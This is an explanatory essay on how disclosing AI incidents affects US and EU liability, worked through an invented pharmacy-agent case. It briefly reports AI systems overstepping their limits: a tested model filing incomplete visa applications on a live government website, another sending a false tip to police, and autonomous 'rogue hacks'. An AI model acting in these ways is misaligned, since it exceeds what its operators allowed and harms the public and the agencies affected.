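# Disclosing AI Incidents: Effects on Liability and Litigation

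## What is an AI incident disclosure, and what liability can follow from it?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit that its operator set. A company discloses an incident when it tells anyone outside the company, such as a regulator, a competitor, an injured customer or the public. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether disclosure helps or hurts a company in court. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), an article about a proposed national database of AI incidents, Caroline Jeanmarie argued that a properly designed reporting system reduces litigation risk. Jeanmarie directs US AI governance at the Future Society, the nonprofit calling for the database. She said that companies in court have to show they acted reasonably, and that one that took part in industry-wide safety monitoring,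 learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements "has documented evidence of due diligence". Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in the same article that such reporting could lead to litigation, and that a proposal with that effect would be unlikely to succeed.

Thierer could accept a narrower reporting scheme for critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities. Jeanmarie would make reports mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary for operational failures and near misses (events that could have become incidents but did not). The legal effect of a disclosure depends a good deal on who receives it, whether the law required it and whether anyone was hurt.

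### Kinds of disclosure

AI developers have built a channel for telling each other about problems, separate from reports to regulators. A regulator may have the power to punish a company that reports a problem, but other companies usually do not. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use that information only for the safety and security purposes the agreement lists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this continuing exchange with incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. The Forum worries that companies will share less if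 joining a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The agreement also binds only its members, so its restrictions on using information do not bind an injured person who sues one of them.

Affected people are the most likely to sue, and some of them can learn what happened only from the company's notice. A public statement reaches them too, along with investors, journalists and every regulator at once. One incident can call for several disclosures, and a company may be handling several incidents at the same time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the US government that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Another of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and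 told the department in early October. The police then used the dates from the disclosure to criticise the delay of about two months.

In the United States, a patchwork of laws determines whether a company must disclose an AI incident. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general federal duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some incidents are covered by laws that apply to companies of all kinds. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states have breach notification laws, which require companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed. California and the European Union have added rules specific to AI.

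Political pressure can lead to disclosures that are neither legally required nor entirely voluntary. In October 2026 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, warned developers that they would not tolerate delayed notification. Yet the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company that reports in response to such a warning may find it hard to claim a protection that a statute reserves for mandatory reports.

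Mandatory and voluntary reporting systems tend to have different purposes. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical US industries and found that few reporting systems both teach an industry about its failures and hold companies responsible for them. The prospect of a fine discourages candid voluntary reports. Mandatory systems therefore often rely on penalties for failing to report, while voluntary ones commonly offer people who report some limited protection from liability.

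An event can count as an AI incident without causing harm, and most safety events cause none. Wei and Heim, who count near misses as incidents, as is common in safety research, cite a hospital study in which 82% of the reported events hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. As Hoefer explains, US federal guidance of October 2026 on training and testing advanced AI covers both incidents and near misses but defines them separately. It treats an agent's significant uninstructed breach of its operator's controls as an incident even if nobody outside the developer feels any effect.

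A negligence or product liability claim generally requires an injury, so a near-miss report does not by itself give anyone such a claim. But if the same fault later hurts someone, the report is proof of notice, meaning that the company knew of the danger by the date it filed. Safety researchers especially want these reports, but the law seldom requires them, so a company that files one usually creates this evidence voluntarily.

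### Who can act against the company, and on what grounds

Injured people and their families sue mainly under tort law, the body of law on compensation for wrongful harm. Their most familiar claim is **negligence**, meaning that the company owed the injured person reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. Developers of the most advanced AI systems already face this liability for physical harm and property damage, as an article in Lawfare points out. Courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the statute exists to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. The injured person normally has to prove that the company was careless, so Jeanmarie's version of the law needs adjusting where it requires the company to prove that it was careful. The company can still use records of care to answer the other side's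 evidence.

**Strict product liability** makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management* describes it as the more favourable theory for injury victims, and Jeanmarie's argument has least to offer under it. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, in The ALI Adviser, criticises one modern definition of a malfunction because it would make a developer liable whenever a safety measure failed, "regardless of how carefully the system was designed". Records of due diligence would be no defence under that definition. They would count for more in a design-defect claim, since many US courts decide those by weighing a design's risks against its benefits and asking whether a safer alternative existed.

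A claim for **failure to warn** alleges that a seller knew of a danger, or should have foreseen it, and did not tell users. Product Law Perspective (2025) describes a federal suit in Florida in which a mother alleged that an AI chatbot platform caused her fourteen-year-old son's suicide. She claimed failure to warn and defective design, which raised the question of whether a chatbot is a "product". Telling a regulator about a danger does not necessarily defeat a failure-to-warn claim, because users needed the warning.

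**Punitive damages** are payments on top of compensation, meant to punish and deter. US courts generally reserve them for malice, recklessness or conscious disregard of a known danger. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that current law limits them too tightly to restrain AI developers. Punitive damages are rare, but proof of what managers knew helps a plaintiff more in seeking them than in seeking any other remedy.

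Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, describes foreseeability as central to tort law and notes that AI companies often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. That defence is easier to make when nobody has seen the failure before. A company that has already described a failure to a regulator will struggle to argue that a later failure of the same kind was unforeseeable.

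Investors can sue if a company's statements misled them about a risk and they lost money when the truth came out, so their case usually concerns what the company told the market and when. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, which Merken and Scarcella note could include concealing known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. The Justice Department could apply existing fraud, securities and computer-crime statutes to the acts of an autonomous system, but it would need to argue that the developer recklessly or knowingly allowed them. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by some senators for a new law that would make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

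### Four protections, tried on one report

A company that asks for "protection" for its report may mean any of four things. An **immunity** bars people from suing or penalising the company for specified conduct. A **use bar** keeps the report out of evidence against the company but lets the other side prove the underlying facts in other ways. A **privilege** lets the company withhold the report from the other side in a lawsuit. A **public-records exemption** lets an agency refuse to release the report to the public.

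An invented case shows how much these differ. Calder sells pharmacies an AI agent that processes repeat prescriptions. On 3 March the agent misreads the units on fourteen orders and doubles the dose, and one patient, Ms Reyes, is hospitalized. On 10 March Calder voluntarily sends a federal agency a two-page report. The report gives the number of orders and the one known injury. It also says that an engineer saw the same error during testing in January, that managers thought it rare and released the agent anyway, and that Calder has now installed a second check on doses. Ms Reyes sues, and a journalist asks the agency for the report.

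The effect of an immunity depends on the conduct it covers. If it covers the dosing failure, Ms Reyes has no case, no matter how poor the January decision was. If it covers only the act of reporting, it would stop a pharmacy from suing Calder for passing confidential order data to the agency, but Ms Reyes's claim would still go ahead. Both are "immunity for companies that report", and it will rarely be clear from a headline which kind is meant.

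A use bar would stop Ms Reyes's lawyer from showing the two pages to the jury. The lawyer could still use discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, to get the agent's logs and the January test results and to question the engineer under oath. If the bar lets the lawyer read the report without using it as evidence, the lawyer can also use it to decide what to ask for. Some use bars restrict only a regulator. For example, pilots and other aviation workers send safety reports to a system that NASA runs, and Wei and Heim explain that the Federal Aviation Administration, with certain exceptions, cannot use those reports in enforcement. A rule limited in this way would protect Calder from the agency's fine but not from Ms Reyes's lawsuit.

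A privilege would let Calder refuse to hand over the report. The engineer would still have to answer questions about January, because this kind of privilege covers only the communication, and the facts can still be proved by other means. Calder would need a statute that creates a privilege for incident reports, since attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made for legal advice, and Calder sent this document to a government agency. People who file reports seem to care about this protection. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded reports from discovery.

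The public-records exemption keeps the journalist from getting the disclosure, but it does not stop the lawsuit, because Ms Reyes's lawyer can ask Calder for its copy. The exemption may still save Calder money, because the other thirteen patients may never find out why their dose was wrong and so may not sue.

| If Calder had only this protection | Can Ms Reyes sue over the dose? | Can her lawyer get the report from Calder? | Can the jury see it? | Can the journalist get it from the agency? |
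|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for the failure | No | No lawsuit in which to ask | No trial | Possibly |
| Immunity for reporting only | Yes | Yes | Yes, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence | Possibly |
| Use bar covering private lawsuits | Yes | Usually | No | Possibly |
| Privilege for the report | Yes | No | No | Depends on the statute |
| Public-records exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence | No |

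"Safe harbour" is a looser term for any rule that reduces or removes a legal consequence for a company that meets stated conditions. It can include one or more of the four protections, or just a smaller fine. A White House memo of 7 December 2026 applies the idea to cyber threats. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the memo tells federal agencies to propose ways of easing the liability that voluntary reports can bring, while companies stay responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report. The agencies have not yet chosen what form this will take, and an instruction to agencies does not by itself remove a private person's right to sue.

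### Liability for the failure and liability from the report

Ms Reyes's claim arose on 3 March, a week before Calder wrote anything, so the report did not create Calder's liability. Nor can the report remove that liability unless an immunity applies. But it can change the evidence. The new dose check suggests that Calder responds to its mistakes. The sentence about January could support a claim for punitive damages, because it suggests that Calder knew of the danger and sold the product anyway.

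Other liability exists only because of the report, or would be much harder to prove without it. Suppose the second check fails and the agent doubles another patient's dose in June. That patient can cite the March report as evidence that Calder had notice of the problem. If Calder told its customers and investors that it had fixed the problem when it had not, the Federal Trade Commission may investigate the false statement and shareholders may sue over it. Hoefer observes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and that this could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

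Jeanmarie's argument is mostly about liability for the failure and whether the company can show that it took care. Thierer is concerned about the lawsuits that the reporting itself may bring, so both could be right about Calder.

Staying silent also carries legal risk, though, and any estimate of how much the report added to Calder's liability has to take that into account. If Calder had kept quiet, the January test results would still be in its files, and Ms Reyes's lawyer could have demanded them in discovery. If she was going to sue anyway, her lawyer learned little from the report that the lawsuit would not have revealed. The report adds most to Calder's liability to the thirteen patients who didn't know anything had gone wrong.

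## How can a disclosed failure be used against the company?

An injured person in the United States must file a complaint before she can demand documents from the company. Federal courts dismiss complaints that do not allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, and a patient who knows only that a medicine made her ill may not have those facts. A public report of the failure can supply them, such as which product failed, when, how many people it affected and what the company had seen beforehand. She may get the report from the company's notice, a journalist or, if no exemption applies, a public-records request. Makers of drugs and medical devices must report failures to the Food and Drug Administration, and plaintiffs' lawyers can request those reports and use them in court.

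A business that deploys an AI agent might also want the developer's report. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, writes that courts have few precedents on whether the developer or the deploying business should pay for harm the agent causes. If Ms Reyes sued her pharmacy, the pharmacy would want Calder's report as much as she did, to shift the blame to Calder. Eastland also describes an administration that wants both reports and lawsuits. Its task force pressed developers to disclose incidents while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

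### Getting the report and showing it to a jury

In a federal lawsuit, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 lets each side obtain relevant, nonprivileged material if the request is proportional to the needs of the case, even if the material would not be admissible at trial. A plaintiff's lawyer will usually ask for everything the company sent to any government agency about the incident, and then for the drafts and the internal emails about what to leave out.

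The plaintiff can usually show the report to a jury too. The hearsay rule normally excludes an out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true, but Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements when the other side offers them. For a company, that includes statements by anyone it authorised to speak, and statements employees made about matters within their jobs while they worked there. Calder's report qualifies, and so would an engineer's chat message about the January test. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the author saw the error personally, or that the statement looked damaging at the time.

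Calder cannot use the same rule to offer its own report as proof that it acts responsibly. It would have to put the engineer on the witness stand or find another exception to the hearsay rule. But if Ms Reyes's lawyer reads out only the sentence about January, Federal Rule of Evidence 106 lets Calder insist on any other part that the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time. A judge may also exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, but a frank admission about the failure in dispute will rarely be excluded on that ground.

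### Earlier failures as proof of notice

If an AI agent doubles a patient's dose in June, she will want the jury to hear about the agent's disclosed failure in March. American courts generally admit evidence of an earlier incident only if the plaintiff shows that it happened in "substantially similar" circumstances. How similar they must be depends on what she wants to prove. In *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca* (1992), a suit over a helicopter engine, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit required a close match when earlier incidents are used to prove that a product was dangerous, but a looser one when they are used only to prove that the maker knew of a possible defect.

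Calder could argue that the two failures came from different products because it had retrained the model since March. The patient would answer that the agent misread units both times. If Calder told the agency that the agent "sometimes misreads units", it described a whole class of failures, which may make it easier for a later plaintiff to show that her injury belongs to that class. A narrower description would help her less, but other companies would also learn less from it.

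Notice makes the June injury foreseeable, which strengthens a negligence claim, because a company must take reasonable steps against a specific danger it knows about. Notice also supports a failure-to-warn claim. Many states require a seller to warn customers about some dangers it discovers after the sale, so Calder's duty to warn its existing pharmacies may have begun when the January test came back, or at the latest in March. If Calder knew and did little, the patient can argue that it consciously disregarded the danger and should pay punitive damages.

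Unlike the June patient, Ms Reyes was injured a week before Calder wrote its report, so the report cannot have given Calder notice before her injury. She can still use it as Calder's admission that it saw the error two months earlier.

### Suits by shareholders

If a public disclosure lowers the share price, investors who bought earlier may sue for fraud. Under the main federal anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, they must show that the company made a materially false or misleading statement knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The fall in the share price helps them show the loss. If the disclosure includes the dates when managers learned of the problem, it may also help show what those managers knew when they reassured the market.

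Neither having an incident nor staying silent about it is fraud in itself. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that an omission violates the securities-fraud rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. In March 2018, for example, Google found that a software flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The share price fell after *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October, and investors sued over what Alphabet had told them before the revelation. A federal appeals court let the core of their case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

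Private AI developers face less risk from such suits until they sell shares to the public, as Anthropic filed to do in October 2026. Investors who buy in a public offering can sue the issuer over a material misstatement in its registration documents without proving intent to deceive.

### Repairs and studies of what went wrong

Calder's second check might well have prevented Ms Reyes's injury, and her lawyer would like to tell the jury how quickly Calder installed it afterward. But Federal Rule of Evidence 407, as published in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, makes later safety measures inadmissible to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair for fear of how it would look in court.

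The exceptions let in a good deal of evidence about repairs. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014), a state rule modelled on the federal one, contains the usual exceptions. A court may admit evidence of a repair to contradict a witness or, if the company disputes the point, to prove ownership, control or the feasibility of precautions. So if Calder argues that no software could have caught the misread units, Ms Reyes can show that Calder's own software was catching them a week later. Even then, the judge may exclude the evidence as too prejudicial or confusing, according to the committee notes in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010).

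The federal rule protects only measures that a company takes after the injury in dispute. Calder installed the second check after Ms Reyes's injury but before the June patient's, so the rule keeps the check out of evidence in Ms Reyes's case but not in the June patient's. State courts apply their own versions of the rule. In California, where many AI developers are based, the state Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's rule does not cover strict product liability.

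A repair is usually easy to recognise, but Rule 407 does not define the measures it covers. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) argues that this gap has led courts to inconsistent results. For incident reports, the most important disagreement is over whether the rule covers a company's analysis of a failure. *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, a section of an evidence treatise, gives the general position that post-accident reviews and studies do not count as remedial measures. This has some logic, since a study does not make anything safer until someone acts on it. Massachusetts takes the opposite view. The Commonwealth's published evidence guide cites a 1988 case that extended the exclusion to the results of a defendant's investigation into an accident.

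Planning an investigation before an incident may make its findings easier to use against the company. *§407 Subsequent Remedial Measures*, a practice guide, cites a Missouri case as authority that the exclusion does not cover measures the defendant had planned before the accident. In that case, the court admitted a railroad's post-accident investigation reports in a suit by an injured worker. If an AI company's incident plan requires a root-cause analysis after every failure, a Missouri court might admit that analysis too. According to Hoefer, the federal guidance of October 2026 asks developers to prepare in this way, by keeping tamper-resistant logs, analysing root causes and writing after-action reports.

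### Investigations run by lawyers

Companies often put a lawyer in charge of an investigation, hoping to keep it out of discovery. The Tenth Circuit's *In re Qwest Communications International* (2006) describes the two protections they rely on, attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine. The work-product doctrine covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare in anticipation of litigation. The other side can still get factual material in those documents by showing a substantial need and no reasonable way to obtain the equivalent elsewhere. Lawyers' opinions and theories receive much stronger protection.

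Neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covers the facts themselves, so the engineer could still have to testify about the January test after telling Calder's lawyers about it. Calder would also struggle to show that it prepared an analysis for a lawsuit if it would have written the analysis anyway, to fix the agent or follow federal guidance. Courts have ordered companies to hand over forensic reports on data breaches for this reason.

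That makes it harder to follow the popular advice in McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), which says that companies should collect incidents internally and have in-house lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, concedes that this will take deliberate design. A lawyer's advice about an incident can be privileged, but the resulting engineering requirement probably is not, because engineers need it to build the product.

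### Why courts have mostly refused a privilege for self-criticism

Some companies have asked for a broader privilege that would protect any candid review of their own failures, whether or not a lawyer was involved. This privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court in Washington, D.C., protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings from a malpractice plaintiff because it reasoned that the public needs hospitals to examine their own care critically.

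Few courts have gone further. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court required a university to give its confidential tenure assessments to an agency investigating discrimination. It held that courts should create new privileges sparingly, especially where Congress has weighed the competing interests and chosen not to provide one.

*Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (9th Cir. 1992) is the fullest treatment of safety records. Kevin Dowling, a ship's first mate, hurt his back when he slipped on oil that he said was leaking from a mooring fitting. The ship's safety committee had discussed the leak. The company gave him heavily redacted excerpts from four sets of minutes and claimed a self-critical analysis privilege for the rest. The trial judge agreed, and the jury found for the company. The appeals court ordered a new trial and told the company to produce the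 minutes.

The judges did not believe that discovery would stop routine safety reviews. Companies conduct them to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations, and carmakers kept doing so even after an internal cost memorandum exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. The court also doubted that such reviews are usually confidential, because warning of a hazard does little good unless people hear the warning. It said it might be unfair to use a self-critical review against a company if the government had required the review, but it saw no such unfairness if the company had chosen to write it. On that reasoning, a company that reports voluntarily has a weaker case for protection than one that is required to report.

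*Dowling* left open whether plaintiffs can obtain a company's investigation of an accident, a question that matters for incident reports. The court thought companies were more likely to tone down these investigations than routine reviews if plaintiffs could read them. It also cited with approval a ruling that had protected the opinions and recommendations in a railroad's accident report. But at least one trial court in the same circuit has since ordered a company to hand over its post-accident root-cause analysis.

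Courts do occasionally accept the privilege. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes *Tice v. American Airlines*, in which a court let the airline withhold outside consultants' reviews from employees who alleged age discrimination. Courts that accept the privilege also require the company to have kept the document confidential, so an AI developer that publishes its analysis would probably lose the privilege. Hospitals have far more reliable protection because state statutes provide it. A court ruling reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1995) cites a count of 46 states with statutes that protect medical peer review.

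### Giving a privileged document to a regulator

If a regulator asks for a privileged analysis, handing it over may win the company some leniency, but everyone suing the company will usually get the document too. During federal investigations that began in 2002, the telephone company Qwest gave the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department more than 220,000 pages of privileged material under written confidentiality agreements, and withheld another 390,000. Shareholders who were already suing asked for the pages the agencies had seen, and a court ordered Qwest to produce them. The Tenth Circuit let the order stand, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as McGrath and Cross (2006) reported in *The Supreme Court Declines to Review Qwest on "Selective Waiver"*.

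Qwest had asked for a rule of "selective waiver", under which a company could show a document to the government and keep it privileged against everyone else. The Eighth Circuit adopted such a rule in a single paragraph of *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), because it feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them. Ten federal appeals courts have rejected the rule, according to *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012).

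The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, became the tenth federal appeals court to reject selective waiver in *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012). During a long dispute over the rights to Superman, a lawyer and producer gave stolen files to federal prosecutors so that they could investigate the theft. The court held that he had waived any privilege against DC Comics, his opponent in a civil suit, even though the prosecutors had promised confidentiality. It reasoned that the privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly to their lawyers, and that encouraging people to speak to the government does not serve that purpose. It also found that companies had kept hiring outside investigators without selective waiver, contrary to the fear behind *Diversified*, and noted that Congress had declined to adopt the rule generally.

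A company can avoid much of this by sending the regulator a plain factual report that leaves out its lawyers' analysis. If it does disclose privileged material to a federal agency, Federal Rule of Evidence 502 extends the waiver to undisclosed documents only if the waiver was intentional and fairness requires a court to consider them together with the disclosed material. Calder's two pages were never privileged, so sending them waived nothing. If Calder had attached its lawyer's memo on the January decision, Ms Reyes could probably get that too.

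### The new product liability rules in the European Union

Claimants in many EU countries have traditionally had little power to demand documents through the courts. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives them more. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to non-business property and loss of personal data.

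Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. A published incident report could help the claimant show that the claim is plausible, and the court could then order the company to disclose its logs and test results.

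Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but eases it with presumptions, all of which the company may try to rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- It presumes that a proven defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
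- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, it presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

An AI company that withholds its logs may lose a case that its opponent could not otherwise have proved. An incident report that admits a breach of a safety requirement could also by itself trigger a presumption against the company.

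Unlike Rule 407, Article 7 of the directive tells courts to take account of any recall or other safety intervention when they decide whether a product was defective, though releasing a better version is not enough by itself to show a defect. But the claimant does not need to prove notice, and the directive provides compensation rather than punitive damages, so an admission about what managers knew does less harm than in the United States. Disclosure could still weaken a manufacturer's defence that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Every published report of a similar failure makes that harder to prove, for competitors as well as for the company that published it.

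In August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, while twelve countries had drafts and five had made no known public progress (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). If a country is late, a claimant generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

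National versions of the directive will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for complex cases easier to trigger. It also notes that many member states do not treat advice from in-house lawyers as privileged. This is a further problem for companies that plan to route incidents through their legal departments. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the directive to lead to more claims.

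The Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament are calling for its return, while the centre-right opposes more regulation.

### How much the report adds to what is already in the files

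Much of the fear about disclosure is actually about keeping written records. McGregor rightly warns that plaintiffs' lawyers hope to find a detailed internal record of AI harms, but they can demand that record whether or not the company shares it with anyone. They can also demand the complaints and bug reports that he says companies already collect under less alarming names. A company cannot simply delete these records, because US law requires it to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit.

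A report still gives a plaintiff an explanation of the failure, which raw logs do not. In *Dowling*, the company had already produced the passages about the leak, and the trial judge thought that was enough. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because a fuller record might show whether the company thought the leak was dangerous, whom it sent to repair it and how quickly it usually responded to hazards. Calder's report gives that kind of explanation in two pages. Without it, Ms Reyes's lawyer might have to search thousands of test results for the January error, and might miss it. The report helps her less if Calder has an internal memo with the same explanation, because her lawyer would get that in discovery too.

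The report can increase what Calder pays by improving plaintiffs' chances of winning and by prompting more people to sue. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ms Reyes has a claim worth $200,000 and would sue with or without the report, which raises her chance of winning from 70% to 75%. That adds $10,000 to Calder's expected payment to her. Suppose a newspaper then publishes the report, and the number of other patients who sue rises from one to five. Each has a claim worth $20,000, and their odds improve by the same amount as hers. Calder's expected payments to them rise from $14,000 to $75,000. The total increase is $71,000. The four extra lawsuits account for $56,000 of it, calculated at the original 70% odds, and the better odds account for the other $15,000.

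The balance would be different if Ms Reyes were the only victim. The report would then alert no other patients, and it would matter mainly if it revealed a fact, such as the January decision, that her lawyer would otherwise have missed and that could lead to punitive damages. The balance would also be different if the thirteen patients already knew about the error from their pharmacies.

Telling people what happened can also limit how long they have to sue. Under the EU directive, a claimant has three years from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. In many US states, the time limit for some injury claims starts only when the victim could reasonably have discovered the cause. Calder may face more claims this year if it tells all fourteen patients in March. But if it keeps quiet, some of them could still sue years later, and Calder would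 then also have to explain its silence.

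## When does sharing incidents help to prove reasonable care?

Jeanmarie's argument that reporting protects a company is about negligence, and it has four steps:

1. A company is negligent if it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken in its position.
2. The usual practice of an industry is evidence of what is reasonable.
3. A company that shares its incidents, studies other companies' reports and fixes the faults they reveal is doing at least as much as most of its industry.
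4. The records it keeps along the way let it prove this to a jury.

The argument works best when the records predate the injury and concern the fault that caused it. Calder wrote its report a week after Ms Reyes's overdose, so the report cannot show that Calder was careful beforehand. The report could help Calder against the June patient, who will use it to prove notice. Calder would answer that it took the error seriously, told an agency and installed a second check. The jury would then have to decide whether one extra check was enough.

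Merely taking part in a sharing scheme is much weaker evidence of reasonable care. Suppose Calder had belonged to an industry database for three years, and another member had reported that its own agent misread units on prescriptions. A jury would want to know who at Calder read the report, whether anyone tested Calder's agent for the same error, and what changed as a result. If Calder could show only that it was a member, it would have almost no evidence that it took care to get doses right.

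The Future Society, where Jeanmarie works, has itself warned that companies might commission outside audits to evade liability, which it called "liability-washing". NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, quotes this warning in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024). NTIA expected better records about AI systems to help both sides in court, because injured people could work out what had caused the harm and companies could learn which practices they could defend.

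Calder also needs a way to get its records into evidence, since it cannot offer its own out-of-court statements as freely as Ms Reyes can offer them against it. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) allows records that a business makes routinely in the course of its work, which will often include test logs and review notes. A report written after an accident may not qualify. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad wanted to use a statement by one of its train drivers, who had died before the trial. He gave it two days after a collision, in an interview with a manager and a representative of the state regulator. The Supreme Court held that the statement was not a routine business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running a railroad.

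### Which claims the records help with

A company can defeat a negligence claim if it uses good records to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care. Such records may help even more against punitive damages, because a company that investigated a warning and tried to fix the fault will rarely look indifferent to the danger, even if the fix failed. Some states also consider what the company did afterwards. Under Minnesota's statute, the amount of punitive damages depends partly on whether the defendant concealed its misconduct and how it behaved after discovering it. So Calder's prompt report could reduce a punitive award to Ms Reyes, although it came too late to show care before her injury.

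Regulators and prosecutors often reduce penalties for companies that look for problems and report them. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, an effective compliance programme takes three points off the score used to set a convicted company's fine. Prompt self-reporting, with full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility, takes off five. A company that unreasonably delays reporting an offence loses the three-point reduction. These rules cover only crimes, and most AI incidents are not crimes.

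The records help least under strict product liability, where some courts exclude such evidence. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a scaffold maker after the trial judge had barred the company from showing that its scaffold met industry standards.

### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

An industry's custom is only evidence of reasonable care, and a court can find a whole industry careless. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast a storm warning, and other tugs on the route heard it and took shelter, but neither of the two tugs had a working receiver. The federal appeals court in New York held their owner liable even though most tug owners did not supply receivers. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an industry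 "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts have the final say on what care requires.

The tug owner in that case had not provided a way to hear other people's warnings. An AI company that ignores a cheap source of incident reports that is open to anyone is in a similar position, and it may not be enough to say that its competitors ignore the reports too. The comparison is weaker when a company cannot get the warnings. For example, Calder, which sells software to pharmacies, could not simply join the Frontier Model Forum's private exchange.

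Industry custom can also count against a company that doesn't follow it. If most medical AI companies came to share reports of dosing errors, Ms Reyes's lawyer could present Calder's failure to take part as evidence of carelessness. But Ms Reyes would still have to show that taking part would have made a difference, for example because another company had reported the same error before March.

### How a shared report can raise the duty of care

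Hand later put the test for negligence into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board to save it. Hand reasoned that a precaution is required when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

**B < P × L**

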